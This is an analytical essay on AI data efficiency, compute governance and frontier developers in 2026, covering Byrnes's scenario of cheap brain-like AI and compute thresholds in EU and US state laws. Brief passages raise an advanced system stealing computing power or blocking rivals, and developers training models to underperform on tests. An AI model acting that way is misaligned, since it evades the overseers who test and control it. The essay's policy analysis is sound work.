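Anthropic launched a coding agent in February 2025, two months before OpenAI, and has led in programming for much of the time since. Having users whose data is especially useful could explain that lead, but putting more effort into code would explain it equally well. Business contracts also commonly stop the developer from training on a customer's material, so the most valuable records may be unavailable.

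Moonshot is a better test, and it indicates that a developer can get close to the leaders without a billion people's conversations. Moonshot has far fewer users than ChatGPT, yet its best model was only three months behind the leaders in December. Other companies can also run its open-weight models, but Moonshot never sees those conversations. Fireworks, an American provider, offers Kimi K3 without retaining any data.

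Usage records can also end up with a company that trains no base model. Sacra notes that Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and kept the relationship with its customers. Cursor, rather than Moonshot, sees which suggestions programmers accept.

Users matter more as a source of money than as a source of data. In early 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, and by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when the company rented expensive short-term capacity. An incumbent can now fund compute with money from customers, while a newcomer has to raise it from investors. The incumbent would keep this advantage even if usage records had no training value, but only as long as its customers stayed. Many companies use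 several models and move their work when a better one appears.

### The developers near the frontier in late 2026

| Country | Leaders | Measured within about seven months of the leaders | Other developers of large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Amazon | Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft AI |
| China | – | Moonshot, Z.ai | DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax |

Seven of these twelve developers are American and five Chinese, if London-based Google DeepMind counts as American because of its owner. The middle column mixes different tests, with Moonshot and Amazon included for overall ability and Z.ai for cyber abilities, where Epoch AI ranks its GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. The last column is the least certain. Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the three leaders were the five developers with the most compute in late 2025, but having chips doesn't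 guarantee a leading model.

All twelve developers pretrained their own base models. Several also trained on other developers' outputs, so "from scratch" is a more accurate description of their models' parameters than of their data. A looser count would add StepFun in China and the makers of K2-Horizon in Abu Dhabi and Motif 3 in South Korea. It would still exclude Cursor, which adapted a model trained by Moonshot.

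Counting models instead of companies gives a much larger number. Epoch AI considers GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. By June 2025, Epoch had identified over 30 such models. One developer can release several a year, so this does not mean that 30 organisations had caught up. At the rental price assumed above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, and Grok 4's training run used 50 times as many operations.

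The same threshold also misses strong models trained with less compute, such as Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 using a little over half of 10^25 operations. Counting the models above a fixed compute threshold, which some laws also use, shows how many were expensive to train by 2023 standards, but it is a poor guide to how many developers are near the frontier in 2026.

### Three actors and three kinds of progress

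Suppose a leading system today requires 100 units of compute and 100 units of data. The leading laboratory has 500 units of compute and 100 of data, so data is what holds it back. A second-rank laboratory or a state has 150 and 20. A small group has 10 of each. If a method needs c units of compute and d units of data to build today's leading system, an actor with C units of compute and D units of data can reach level

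s = min(C/c, D/d),

where today's leading system is level 1 and a level-2 system needs twice as much of both. The "min" means that whichever resource is scarcer sets the limit.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Within one method, extra compute cannot make up for missing data, or the reverse.
- Every actor learns of a new method at once and keeps using the old one if that gets it further.
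- Nobody copies, steals or downloads another developer's model.
- Holdings of compute and data stay fixed, and staff and customers make no difference.

| Actor | Today | Data needs fall tenfold, compute needs double | Data needs fall tenfold, compute needs stay | Both fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Second-rank laboratory or state | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
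| Small group | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

When data needs fall and compute needs double, all three actors have enough data for today's leading system, but only the leader has enough compute. The second-rank laboratory improves a good deal but still can't build that system. The small group keeps the old method and gains nothing, because the new one would take it only to level 0.05.

When compute needs stay the same, the second-rank laboratory passes level 1. The small group now has all the data it needs but only a tenth of the compute, so it remains where it started. It reaches today's leading system only when both needs fall tenfold, but by then the leader is at level 10 and the ratio between them is the same as at the start.

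The numbers in this example favor the followers. The second-rank laboratory has almost a third of the leader's compute, a much larger share than MiniMax or Z.ai could afford in 2025 compared with Anthropic. The small group qualifies only because its 10 units of compute are exactly a tenth of what a leading system requires, and it would not qualify with 9.

Most of the techniques that have clearly saved data belong in the column where compute needs rise, and they multiply those needs by far more than two. Kim and colleagues' ensembles needed roughly 12 times the compute for a data saving much smaller than tenfold. If a tenfold saving took 12 times the compute in this example, the new method would bring the leader only to level 0.42, and nobody would use it. Better selection of public text is the main technique that lowers both needs, but the twelvefold saving that Patel and Han measured took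 six years and came from very small models.

If 100 units of compute stand for the $700 million Grok 4 run, the "small" group has $70 million to spend, which makes it a well-funded start-up. A group with $1 million could download a model that somebody else has trained in an afternoon, but to match the Grok 4 run itself, it would need the cost to fall 700-fold. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.49-fold, that would take about four and a half years, provided that the group could also get the data.

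## What would follow if machines learned from as little data as people do

Most of the data savings so far came gradually or required extra compute, so developers with large computing budgets stayed ahead. A sudden gain that cut the need for both data and compute by a factor of thousands could change that. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* that this will happen. Byrnes, who studies the brain to anticipate the dangers of future AI, expects a small group to build a system far more capable than any person, with little money and almost no warning. He admits that few AI safety researchers agree. Most of them expect large language models to keep improving until they reach that level.

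### Byrnes's argument

The human brain shows that learning from little data is possible. A person learns language from perhaps a hundred-thousandth of the text that a leading model is given. Byrnes thinks that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout and starts from random connections. The plan for the whole brain fits in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with brains of this design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found.

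Byrnes argues that language models lack this core. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which gives them a fast start but makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model trained on text without grammar would not. He therefore expects a different kind of algorithm to overtake language models, probably in 5 to 25 years.

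His third premise is that the new algorithm will need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level ability from scratch, using about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

The last premise is that turning a version nobody notices into a superintelligent one would take little work. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years of research, over two years at most. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to pass it. Developers could then add artificial neurons, run the system faster and copy it.

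If all four premises hold, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build such a system once they knew how. They might not release an early version, because cheap training would remove the pressure to earn money from it. Governments that monitored only the largest data centres would miss most of these groups.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because people bring a lot of knowledge to any new task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay written partly in reply to Byrnes, describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues with a simple video game. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players could no longer tell a ladder from a wall, players took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. Part of what looks like a better learning algorithm in people is therefore knowledge they already had. Byrnes replies that even after the equivalent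 of 18 years in virtual worlds, books and videos, no existing program could learn to drive in 30 hours. That comparison is fairer because it allows the program earlier learning too, but it still leaves a gap between programs and people.

The same essay disputes the second premise. It argues that the missing pieces are mostly familiar, such as learned models of the world and better continual learning, and that the main work left is to scale and combine them. Byrnes's own test of general intelligence is whether an AI can found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects that language models will never pass it.

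### The compute in a human upbringing

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020) gives an independent estimate for the third premise. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how many operations a second would be enough to match the brain. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, which Carlsmith thinks would probably cover learning too.

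Carlsmith judges it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are necessary at under 10 per cent. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so the central figure gives

10^15 × 6.3 × 10^8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations.

The table compares this with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations and again assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100.

| Operations a second | Operations over 20 years | Compared with Grok 4's training | Rental cost |
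|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | one 80,000th | $9,000 |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | one 800th | $900,000 |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | one eighth | $90 million |
| 10^21 | 6 × 10^29 | 1,300 times as much | $900 billion |

The central estimate is almost exactly the amount of compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. If that estimate is right, developers have had enough hardware for years and lack only the algorithm. But the range is so wide that it includes both amounts of compute a hobbyist could afford and amounts no company could.

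Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to run a brain-like system with the right software, and warned that creating that software could be very hard. Multiplying his estimate by 20 years assumes that the system learns while it runs, as quickly as a person does, and starts with whatever evolution gave a newborn. The calculation also leaves out failed attempts. A thousand full-length failures at the central estimate would take more compute than training Grok 4 did, although researchers could test most ideas on a smaller scale.

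Byrnes's guess is about 30 times lower than the central figure. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is 2 × 10^22 operations, and renting the hardware to perform them would cost about $28,000. A gaming card that performs 10^14 operations a second would take more than six years, so the single card is best read as a figure of speech. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which would take about two months.

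Memory could be a tighter limit than processing power. A machine that needed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would have to hold 100 terabytes. A server with eight H200 chips, the kind often used to run a leading model, has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so the machine would need about 90 servers. A start-up could rent that many, but they would not fit in a basement. However, nobody knows whether an artificial system needs a parameter for every synapse, and Byrnes thinks much of the brain's detail does nothing useful.

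### Whether the first version would be cheap

Even if a mature version needed little compute, the first one might need a lot. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes under *Foom & Doom 1*, expects early versions to need perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. Using Carlsmith's central figure, that is 6 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than Grok 4's training. Only the largest developers could then build the first version. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed would take more than six years to fall to the human level. At tenfold a year, it would take three.

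Greenblatt also expects researchers to combine a half-finished version with language models, which would make progress smoother and more visible. He estimates from AlphaZero's training that going from skilled play to play far beyond the best human's takes 30 to 300 times more compute. At that ratio, a system that reached human level for $900,000 would need $26 million to $260 million to become strongly superhuman. Many companies could pay that, but tens of thousands of small groups could not.

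Byrnes answers that something would have to hold back progress for years without also preventing the first impressive results, and he cannot think what it would be. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), he estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core algorithm of language models since 2018 have raised efficiency by less than a factor of ten. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the limit of a new approach.

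Byrnes gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 training in 2019. A programmer can now match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better algorithms for 5, and software better fitted to the chips for 2.5. Only the last two, a combined factor of 12.5, would carry over to a system that did not rely on a training dataset. As a rough estimate, if the first brain-like system were that much less efficient than a mature one, it would cost about $11 million instead of $900,000, which many start-ups could still afford.

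I think Greenblatt is more likely than Byrnes to be right about the first version, because GPT-2 is a poor guide to how a new approach starts.

OpenAI trained it about two years after the Transformer appeared, when researchers had already removed many of the Transformer's early inefficiencies. A group with a promising small experiment could also raise money for a huge training run without waiting for the method to become cheap.

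### Less data, but more compute

Learning from less data need not take less compute. Byrnes agrees, and says he bases his low compute estimate mainly on what he thinks the brain computes, not on how little data it uses. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most known ways of closing the gap would raise total compute.

Game-playing programs are the clearest example. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of how a game works and uses it to simulate moves before making them. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human benchmark in 15 of 26 Atari games, though it did very badly in some that require long exploration. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training. Both replace real experience with simulated experience, which takes computing power to generate.

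Some methods save both data and compute. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid simulations before training it on ordinary text. The model then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch, and did better than one first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. These savings were small, and the essay predicts that such easy gains will run out. It concludes that training a human-level system would take at least 1,000 times the compute of the best gaming card.

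That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because many companies could still afford the training at the low end of the essay's range, a thousand gaming cards costing a few million dollars. The objection rules out training at home, but it restricts the technology to leading laboratories only if the true figure is several hundred times higher than that.

### What the leading laboratories would do

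Leading laboratories can make money without building models that learn from as little data as people do. As Patel explains in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model can do that reading once, and then any number of copies of it can work. A $700 million training run spread over 10 billion sessions costs 7 cents a session. This weakens the commercial pressure to solve the problem and leaves room for start-ups to try.

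According to Patel, the laboratories plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers find an algorithm that learns from less data. If that works, the companies with the most compute would probably find the algorithm first, since they could run the most automated researchers and experiments. Byrnes, however, expects language models to remain ordinary research tools that help whoever uses them.

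Large developers would also benefit more than small groups if the method leaked, though both could do things they couldn't do before. If one system working at human speed needs 10^15 operations a second, it would occupy about two and a half H100s. A group with 1,000 H100s could then run 400 copies, while OpenAI, with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could run about 680,000, or 1,700 times as many.

Byrnes answers that a head start might matter more than the number of chips. An advanced system could steal computing power or use its lead to block rivals. Whether it could do so before a large company caught up depends on how long the method stayed secret and how well other companies protected their computers. 400 expert-level copies might be enough for a group that only wanted to cause damage, no matter how many OpenAI had.

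### Who is trying in 2026

Investors have put more than $2 billion into two companies pursuing this kind of learning.

| Company | Money raised | Latest valuation | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion in October | $6 billion | train models with far less data and compute |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion in April 2026 | $5 billion | reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning |

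Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company, had no product on sale by October. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The Decoder reports that it may replace gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters. These are still aims and estimates. According to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026), co-founder Aidan Smith suspects that data-efficient models could be larger than today's and no cheaper to run.

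The company's funds would pay for about 1,300 training runs at Carlsmith's central figure, or 13 if the figure is instead 10^17 operations a second. If the central figure is right, the company is limited by ideas rather than compute. A breakthrough might also soon spread beyond this small company, because it plans to sell its technology to other companies and its investors include Nvidia and Alphabet's venture arm, GV.

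David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (CFi.CN, 2026) calls its first funding round the largest of its kind in Europe. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company wants to apply the methods behind those programs much more widely. Silver's published successes came at DeepMind, in games with exact rules, so they do not show that the plan will work elsewhere. A company that avoids human data can also still depend on large computers. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that Ineffable has chosen Google Cloud to supply its Nvidia chips.

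Q Labs has published more measurable results than either, including a 12.9-fold data saving on its Slowrun benchmark, though that saving took far more compute than ordinary training. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake". *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks on small, carefully filtered datasets, with unusually large adjustments at each step. It predicts that this would save compute as well as data, which a well-funded start-up could test.

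### Early signs of a sudden change

The simplest sign of progress toward human data efficiency would be a tenfold reduction in the data needed on a public benchmark such as Slowrun, with no more compute than an ordinary run. The evidence would be stronger if the reduction grew with larger models and datasets, since many techniques that work on small models help less on larger ones.

Learning a practical skill quickly would be harder to fake. A general system might, like a person, learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours or to control an unfamiliar robot arm in an afternoon. Its developers would have to show that it had not already trained on millions of hours of similar recordings. It would be even more striking if a group of agents developed a grammatical language without ever seeing one.

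A laboratory's spending could also provide evidence that it had solved the problem. It would no longer need hundreds of experts for each new skill, so its payments to companies such as Mercor should fall while its models kept improving in new fields. Falling payments alone would prove little, because the laboratory might have replaced the experts with synthetic data or another developer's answers.

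Greenblatt's account implies that several of these signs would appear a year or more before a small group could build a dangerous system. Byrnes expects the crucial work to look like an obscure research topic until shortly before such a system is built, so if he is right, a lack of signs should not reassure us. In that case, the results most worth watching for would be small, such as a program that learns several unrelated toy tasks from very few examples, without pretraining, on ordinary hardware.

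## What this means for governing AI through computing power

Most existing laws on advanced AI identify developers by how much computing power they use, so they would miss a group that could train a dangerous system on ordinary hardware. For developers that still need large computers, less dependence on data could make these laws more or less effective, depending on what replaces the data.

### Why governments chose computing power

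*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governing AI through computing power. A leading training run takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep a buyer from getting them. Computing operations are easy to count and report. Finally, a government has to deal with only a few firms, because a few companies dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture and the supply of the lithography machines that manufacturers need.

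Data is much harder to control than compute. Anyone can copy a dataset, and the original owner still has it. The same is true of algorithms and trained models. Once K2-Horizon's developers had published their training data, no government could take it back. Data is also hard to measure. A regulator could count tokens, but Heim and Koessler (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024) point out that data varies in quality and type along many dimensions, whereas compute is a single number. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model or its data.

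Heim and Koessler still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss more ability, and more ability more risk, but none of these links is exact. They therefore want a compute threshold to serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also treats compute as an imperfect measure and gives ease of use as the main reason for relying on it.

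Training compute already depends on the amount of data, because pretraining takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. If a new method reached the same result with a tenth of the text, one pass and a model of the same size, compute would also fall tenfold. If the developer instead made up for the missing text by training on the rest ten times, compute would stay the same. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. A single pass would have taken less than 10^21.

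### The rules at the end of 2026

| Law | Threshold in operations | Other test | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | the Commission can add models below the threshold | notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
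| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | same as California | similar to California, but report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | same as California | similar to New York, plus yearly independent audits | disclosure statements from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The EU law sets two thresholds for training compute. Above 10^23 operations, the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as "general-purpose", which brings duties on documentation and copyright. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. A developer must estimate its compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross that threshold. It can seek an exemption by supplying evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, but safeguards it has added do not count.

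The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, using criteria in Annex XIII of the law. These include the number of parameters, the quality and quantity of the training data, the model's abilities and its number of users. The data criterion becomes less useful as data efficiency rises, because a small dataset no longer indicates a weak model. Data quality matters more, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it. For an efficient model such as Kimi K2.5, test results would be much better evidence of its abilities than a token count.

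The three American state laws closely resemble one another. New York rewrote its law in March to follow California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois then became the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has less than $500 million in revenue must still publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The computing threshold is high enough to miss some important models, including GPT-5 if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right.

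American export controls aim to limit how much compute a developer can gather, whereas the EU and state laws attach duties to compute that a developer already has. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, regardless of what the buyer plans to train on them, and it has changed the limits several times. A Chinese company may still be able to use chips in another country, and Moonshot's warning about losing overseas computing power suggests that this access matters a great deal.

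### Which operations count

A developer that replaces data with compute may use the compute to generate text, do reinforcement learning or train a teacher model, and the laws treat these uses differently.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | counts, including discarded samples | no specific rule |
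| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | does not count | no specific rule |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | does not count | no specific rule |
| Training a reward model | does not count | no specific rule |

Under the EU guidelines, developers have to count the computation used to generate samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it has to count the operations for all 100. On a natural reading, this also covers failed attempts in self-play, which often far outnumber the successful ones. Computation used in failed research experiments does not count. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on them.

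The state laws use nearly the same sentence to define what counts toward a model's total computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the California text, includes the first training run as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". So do the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. None of the definitions mentions synthetic data, so a regulator could argue that generating training text is part of training, and a developer could argue that it isn't.

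According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original law covered models that a developer had made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The March amendment removed this clause, which would have missed most small groups anyway. At $2 an hour to rent an H100 chip, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 would have cost roughly $1,000.

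The EU's exemption for teacher models mainly helps companies that train on a competitor's answers. If a company distils its own large model, the Commission may treat the smaller one as a later stage of the same model, in which case the original duties still apply. A company that uses a competitor's model has to count only its own training and the operations that generated the answers. If it collected 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together, from a teacher that uses a trillion parameters per token, generating them would take 8 × 10^23 operations, or 8 per cent of the EU threshold. The company would not have to count the 10^26 or more operations that may have gone into training the teacher.

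Downloading a model raises a similar problem. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that starts from existing parameters normally has to count the compute that produced them, though a separate compute test applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars has not used that much compute itself, so it probably falls outside the definition. The law firm Cooley still advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the definition covers them.

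### How lower data needs could strengthen these rules

If compute replaces data, developers would depend more on something that governments can count and restrict. Private datasets may have kept some newcomers out, but governments could not easily use them to control AI development. Losing that barrier would matter less if every newcomer had to buy or rent a very large number of chips.

The experiments with small datasets show how strong this effect could be. Chinchilla's training run was far below the EU threshold. If q0's results held at that scale, matching Chinchilla with a thirteenth of its text would take at least four times the computing power set by the EU threshold, and perhaps more than the state threshold. This assumes that regulators would count the whole ensemble as one model. Export controls would also be more effective, because a developer short of chips could not use this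 method to make up for missing data.

Reinforcement learning strengthens the case. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much, and at most 14 per cent for any general model they knew of. That advice is now out of date, because developers get more of their improvement from post-training than they did then, and self-play can use as many attempts as a developer can afford. The legislators who also counted compute used for reinforcement learning made the better choice.

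At present, though, it is mostly the leading developers who have a reason to use more computing power in place of data, and they are already above the thresholds. Newcomers can still download more public text than they can afford to train on.

### How they could weaken them

The compute needed for a fixed ability falls every year. Suppose that a new ability first requires 10^25 operations, and that better methods cut this threefold a year, an uncertain but reasonable rate. After t years it requires

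10^25 / 3^t operations.

This falls to 10^24 when 3^t = 10, so t = ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years. It falls to 10^23 after another 2.1 years. The rental costs below also assume that chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year.

| Date, if the ability first appears in January 2027 | Operations needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10^25 | $14 million |
| January 2028 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $3.1 million |
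| February 2029 | 10^24 | $600,000 |
| March 2031 | 10^23 | $26,000 |

In February 2029, a developer could reproduce the ability with a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's main duties. From March 2031, the model would fall below the compute level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. The two dates would be January 2028 and January 2029 with a tenfold yearly gain, or late 2031 and late 2036 with a 1.6-fold gain.

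An ability stays covered for longer if the training it first requires is well above a threshold. One that first took 5 × 10^26 operations, as many as were used to train Grok 4, would fall below the state threshold after 1.5 years and below the EU's after 3.6. These figures are for a developer that trains from scratch with the latest methods. If efficiency gains are smaller at small scale, as some of the evidence suggests, the computation required would fall more slowly.

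Distillation can be much faster. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 performed nearly as well as R1 in competition mathematics. Even if a regulator counted the pretraining of the Qwen model it was built on, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

Narrow models fall outside these rules whatever their size. The state laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. Under the EU guidelines, for example, a model that simulates physical systems is outside the rules for general-purpose models even at 10^24 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and Koessler were unsure that such a threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools use about a hundredth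 of the compute of general models, and the quality of their data matters more.

How serious these gaps are depends on what the thresholds are for. If they are meant to help regulators learn about new abilities when they first appear, it is not a failure when an old ability drops below the threshold. The EU law roughly fits this purpose, since it defines high-impact abilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. If the thresholds are meant to keep a particular dangerous ability away from small groups, a fixed threshold can only delay those groups from getting it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the biggest compute users addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". California's legislators acknowledged in their law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

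### Which ways of saving data the rules cover

| Way of saving data | What replaces the data | Coverage by compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models and repeated passes | more operations in the developer's own run | full |
| Ensembles | several training runs | unclear, and the EU leaves out the training of teachers if the developer distils them |
| Private rewriting of text | operations to generate the rewrites | full in the EU, unclear in the states |
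| Published rewrites | somebody else's compute | only the training on them |
| Self-play and reinforcement learning | a large number of attempts | full, but small runs stay far below the thresholds |
| Better-chosen text | knowledge of what to select | none, because compute falls too |
| Examples in the prompt | somebody else's finished model | none |
| Fine-tuning a downloaded model | somebody else's pretraining | partial in the EU, little in the states |
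| Distillation | a stronger model's answers | only the student's side |

Compute thresholds work when a developer replaces data with a lot of its own computation, but they work badly when the developer relies on a model someone else trained. They also cover steadily less as methods improve. Self-play shows that whether a threshold covers a training run depends as much on the run's size as on the method. Bailey and colleagues' experiment used about 3.3 × 10^20 operations after pretraining, one thirty-thousandth of the EU threshold, yet it made an existing model much better at formal proofs.

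Export controls make it harder for the countries they target to use any method that takes many chips, including large-scale self-play and pretraining a model as large as Kimi K3. They do little to prevent fine-tuning or small distillation runs, which take only a few chips.

### Thresholds that move

Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep covering the ability in the example, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 in just over four years. A run of that size would by then cost about $26,000, so the law would apply to many university groups and start-ups, most of them harmless. Heim and Koessler see this as the main problem with lower thresholds, because the burden on small developers and the cost of oversight keep growing.

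They also see reasons to raise a threshold. Experience may show that models just above it are safe, and cheaper chips bring more small developers over it every year. Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, that would be 5 × 10^25 operations. But a developer could then be unsure of its own duties, because they would depend on a competitor's compute, which the competitor may keep secret.

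The existing laws can be updated, some faster than others. The Commission can change the EU threshold through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes for the Legislature to adopt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The review's stated aim is to keep the law focused on the frontier. Because the largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, that aim will probably push the threshold up and leave more older abilities uncovered.

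### Tests of what a model can do

Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly than counting the operations used to train it. If a model can help somebody build a weapon, it matters little whether its developer used 10^24 operations or 10^26. Testing would also cover distilled models and efficient ones such as Kimi K2.5.

The main objection to tests is that somebody has to decide which models to test, and a model can be tested only once it exists. Without a first filter, a regulator would have to test thousands of fine-tuned models. Tests can also miss abilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so a model that passes today may fail after somebody else fine-tunes it. A developer can also choose convenient tests or train its model to do badly on them. Even so, tests are the most useful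 addition to a compute threshold, because they can catch dangerous models that fall below it and clear harmless ones that exceed it.

Effective compute is a measure meant to combine the two approaches. It is the number of operations used, multiplied by an estimate of how much methods have improved. But nobody knows the multiplier. After four years, it would be 81 if methods improved threefold each year and 10,000 if they improved tenfold. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now, partly because checking it could require a developer to reveal its methods.

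### Duties on companies

A law could regulate a company as a whole instead of each model. It would then apply whether the company's latest improvement came from pretraining, distillation or a method invented after the law was written. The American states have partly done this with their revenue test, but the test covers only companies that have also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

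Revenue is a poor guide to danger. Flapping Airplanes, for example, has plenty of money but had no product on sale by October 2026. If its data-efficient methods worked, it could build a very capable system while staying below both the compute threshold and the revenue test. New York's original law used spending instead, and applied to companies that had spent over $5 million on compute for one frontier model and over $100 million in total. A test based on all research spending would be better still for companies like Flapping Airplanes. The main objection to any company test is that it leaves out small groups, which a cheap dangerous ability would eventually reach.

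Governments could also regulate cloud companies, for example by requiring them to check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute. Heim and Koessler support this partly because it would affect only a few companies. The checks would make overseas rentals easier to detect, but a customer could still avoid notice by splitting a training run between providers or training a small enough model.

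### Controls on access to outputs

The owner of a closed model can try to limit distillation by verifying customers, looking for accounts that send suspiciously similar requests, and hiding the model's detailed reasoning. Governments could require such measures or help companies share information about suspicious accounts. Of the remedies considered here, only these measures act directly on distillation, which compute thresholds barely cover.

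Stricter checks on customers would probably slow followers down more than stop them. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported show that detection is possible, but also that a determined company can collect a great deal of data before it is caught. Stricter checks would also make the models harder to use for honest customers, including researchers who study the models' safety.

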